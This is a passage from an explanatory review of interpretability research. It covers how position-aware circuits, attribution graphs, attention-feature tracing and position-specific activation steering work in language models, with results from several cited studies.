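For this task, M is the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a method that ignores positions has to keep an edge at every position or at none. But a circuit that keeps an edge only where the task requires it still describes what the model does more precisely.

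### Aligning texts of different lengths

The prompts about years all have the same number of tokens, so position 3 always has the same role. In most datasets, the role of a given position varies between prompts. For example, if one prompt begins "The war" and another begins "The Black Plague", every later word is at a different position in the two prompts.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every text into the same series of labeled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" both become the subject span. For an edge e between two spans, the score adds up all matching token-level edges in a text and averages over the texts in the dataset D:

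score(e) = (1/|D|) × Σ over texts x of Σ over matching edges e′ of score_x(e′)

Summing scores within a span brings back some of the original cancellation problem on a smaller scale. If an edge scores +30 at "Black" and −30 at "Plague", the subject span gets zero. The results therefore depend on how the tokens are divided into spans. When a language model wrote the schema for the task about years, it put all four digits of the first year in one span, and the smaller circuits were less faithful than those from a schema written by people. When the researchers also told it which tokens had large gradients, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did, and most of the difference in faithfulness disappeared.

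They also tested the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, and a gender-bias task in Llama 3 8B. In each case, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes. But the spans must come in the same order in every text, so prompts that mention Mary first and prompts that mention John first needed separate circuits.

### The share at the prediction position

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how attribution is distributed across positions in a copying task. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to continue sequences of the form A B C D … A B C with D. Between 64 and 74 percent of the absolute attribution was at the last prompt token. Summing the signed scores over positions would have cancelled out 7 to 13 percent of the total.

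If attribution were spread evenly over the five positions that could receive any, each would have 20 percent, so attribution really is concentrated at the last position. A researcher with limited time has good reason to start there. But the other four positions still have 26 to 36 percent between them, and three features of the measurement favor the last position or leave out earlier ones.

The original and altered prompts were identical at the first 17 positions, so attribution there was zero by construction. These positions include the first D, the token the model has to copy. D therefore scores zero, even though deleting the information there would presumably ruin the prediction.

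Every effect on the prediction must also pass through the last prompt token. If attention brings a signal there from an earlier token and several components then process it in turn, each step adds to the last position's share. The share therefore reflects how much processing happens at that position, not where the information came from.

The task is a third reason for caution, because it requires a single token of output and little processing of meaning. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), by contrast, the route begins at an earlier word.

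*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* examines how Pythia 1B makes a verb agree with its subject. By intervening on one edge at a time, it traces the subject's number, singular or plural, from the subject's position to the prediction position through a few attention heads. Two of these heads, both in layer 15, read almost entirely from the subject, and none of the heads in the circuit read from the determiners.

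Removing the edges at other positions directly tests whether those positions matter. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), an early study that scored each edge at each position, ran this test on a recurrent model, but the same logic applies to transformers. Removing all the edges leaving layer 39 except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent. This supports ignoring that layer's output at other positions, but not its input, because the layer receives the names at their own, earlier positions and carries them to the last token.

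Even when a circuit specifies exact positions, other circuits may work too. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for rare and common tokens and found many differences in their edges, but no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

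### Attribution graphs

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs show where information moves but say little about its content. Attribution graphs use features instead. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature comes from a cross-layer transcoder, the stand-in for the model's MLPs that also revealed candidate rhymes at a line break. A node is one feature at one position and layer, and the graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the possible outputs and whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

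A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s → t) is the sum over all direct routes from s to the target feature t, including those through attention to other positions. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much each earlier feature contributed.

For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and lead to features for the letters D, A and G at the last prompt token. A graph restricted to that token would contain the letter features but not the words they come from.

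For the edges to add up like this, every step between features has to be linear. Attention isn't linear, because its weights come from a softmax over products of hidden states. Ameisen and colleagues therefore held the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt. The graph can then show that information moved from "Digital" to the end, but not why a head attended to "Digital". In the same example, "National" has almost no influence on the output. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

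The features also only approximate the MLPs they replace. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of the test prompts. For each graph, the researchers add the remaining error back so that the output matches exactly, but the original model may still reach that output in a different way. To check this, they change features in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. The two mostly agree.

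### Why a head attends where it does

In July 2025, the same group at Anthropic extended the graphs to attention itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score before the softmax, which multiplies the state at the attending position by the state at the earlier one. If each state is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

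score = Σ over i, j of a(i) × b(j) × [f(i)ᵀ W f(j)] + remainder

Here a(i) is the activity of feature i at the attending position, b(j) is the activity of feature j at the earlier position, f(i) and f(j) are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to every edge between positions, so they know which heads to examine.

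For example, one prompt mentions happy visits to Aunt Sally, then starts a second sentence that breaks off right after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The older graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model selected that token. The new analysis found that the heads responded to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had already moved the information that this was an aunt's name from the first "Aunt" to "Sally".

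When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. They changed only the information that selected heads used to decide where to attend, not the content those heads copied. So part of the reason for the model's choice was at "Sally", many tokens before the answer.

The method also helped with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The older graph linked the letter B directly to the answer "B". The new one showed that heads at the end attend to features that mark the correct option and are active at its tokens. To test this, the researchers weakened these features at option B and added them at A or C.

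These explanations cover a head's score for one position, but the attention weight depends on the scores for every position. If "Sally" scores 4 and the only other token scores 0, "Sally" gets 98 percent of the weight. If the other token also scores 4, "Sally" gets 50 percent, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the features that lower the scores of competing tokens, but they have to find the important ones by hand. In models with rotary position encoding, scores also depend on distance, which the features don't capture.

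Other heads can also compensate. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", the researchers had to alter 3 to 10 percent of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they held the attention of all other heads fixed. They also had to switch from transcoders to sparse autoencoders to track individual heads. As a result, the steps through MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came from.

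*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the directions in queries and keys that encode a chosen property, such as the labels that bind a person to an object. It then calculates how much of the attention score these directions account for, which directly measures how incomplete the explanation is. The researcher has to choose the property in advance.

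### Where to steer

The choice of position also limits what steering can change. Because attention is causal, adding a vector to the hidden state at position i after layer l can affect only the higher layers at that position and later ones. The keys and values of all earlier tokens stay the same.

When a 32-layer model processes a 1,000-token prompt, its key-value cache has 32,000 entries, counting one per token and layer. Changing the last prompt token's hidden state after layer 15 alters 17 entries, one in each of layers 16 to 32. Making the change at token 250 can affect about 12,000 entries, because later tokens attend to the altered state and pass on its effects, although many of these effects may be tiny.

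When a model answers a sum with one token, changing the last position in a late enough layer can be enough to change the answer. In a longer reply, every new token also attends to the unchanged prompt. Many steering methods, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, therefore alter the activations at each new token, but leave those of the user's prompt unchanged. Whether steering works at all can also depend on which position is steered, as it did for rhymes in most of the models that Maar and colleagues tested.

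In August 2026, Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared one position with several. Their method trains a small network to read the hidden state r at a chosen position and add a vector to it:

r′ = r + a × ‖r‖ × u(r)

The network sets both the direction u and the strength a for each input. It altered either the last prompt token alone or five tokens, located one quarter, one half, three quarters and seven eighths of the way through the prompt and at its end. The main test was αNLI, where a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. With changes in three layers, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 71.1 percent accuracy with five positions and 65.5 percent with the last token alone.

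The researchers ran the same comparison on larger models and on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag (how a situation continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

| Model | Test | No change | Last token | Five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | αNLI | 50.8% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HellaSwag | 74.1% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PIQA | 68.6% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
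| Qwen2.5-3B | αNLI | 66.6% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 63.0% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PIQA | 74.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | αNLI | 77.6% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HellaSwag | 86.0% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PIQA | 84.7% | 85.0% | 85.1% |

Using five positions gave better results every time. The gain was largest on the smallest model, at 5.6 points, and the 7B model hardly benefited on PIQA. Each result comes from a single training run. A repeat of the main comparison gave 70.5 and 66.0 percent.

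Other runs suggest that the benefit of changing five positions instead of one doesn't come from making a larger total change to the model. Raising the limit on the strength of the change at the last token from 0.3 to 0.5 improved accuracy on αNLI only from 65.5 to 65.9 percent, and also altering seven layers instead of three brought it to 66.6 percent. The benefit probably comes from the last prompt token attending, in higher layers, to the altered states at earlier positions. It can't come from later words attending to the cache, because the model answers with a single choice.

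The results may not carry over to ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every input. The network was trained on the correct answers and can adjust to its input at each position, so five positions also give it more information. Luo and colleagues chose positions by how far through the prompt they were, regardless of the words there. Even so, three positions achieved 94 percent of the gain that five had over the last token.
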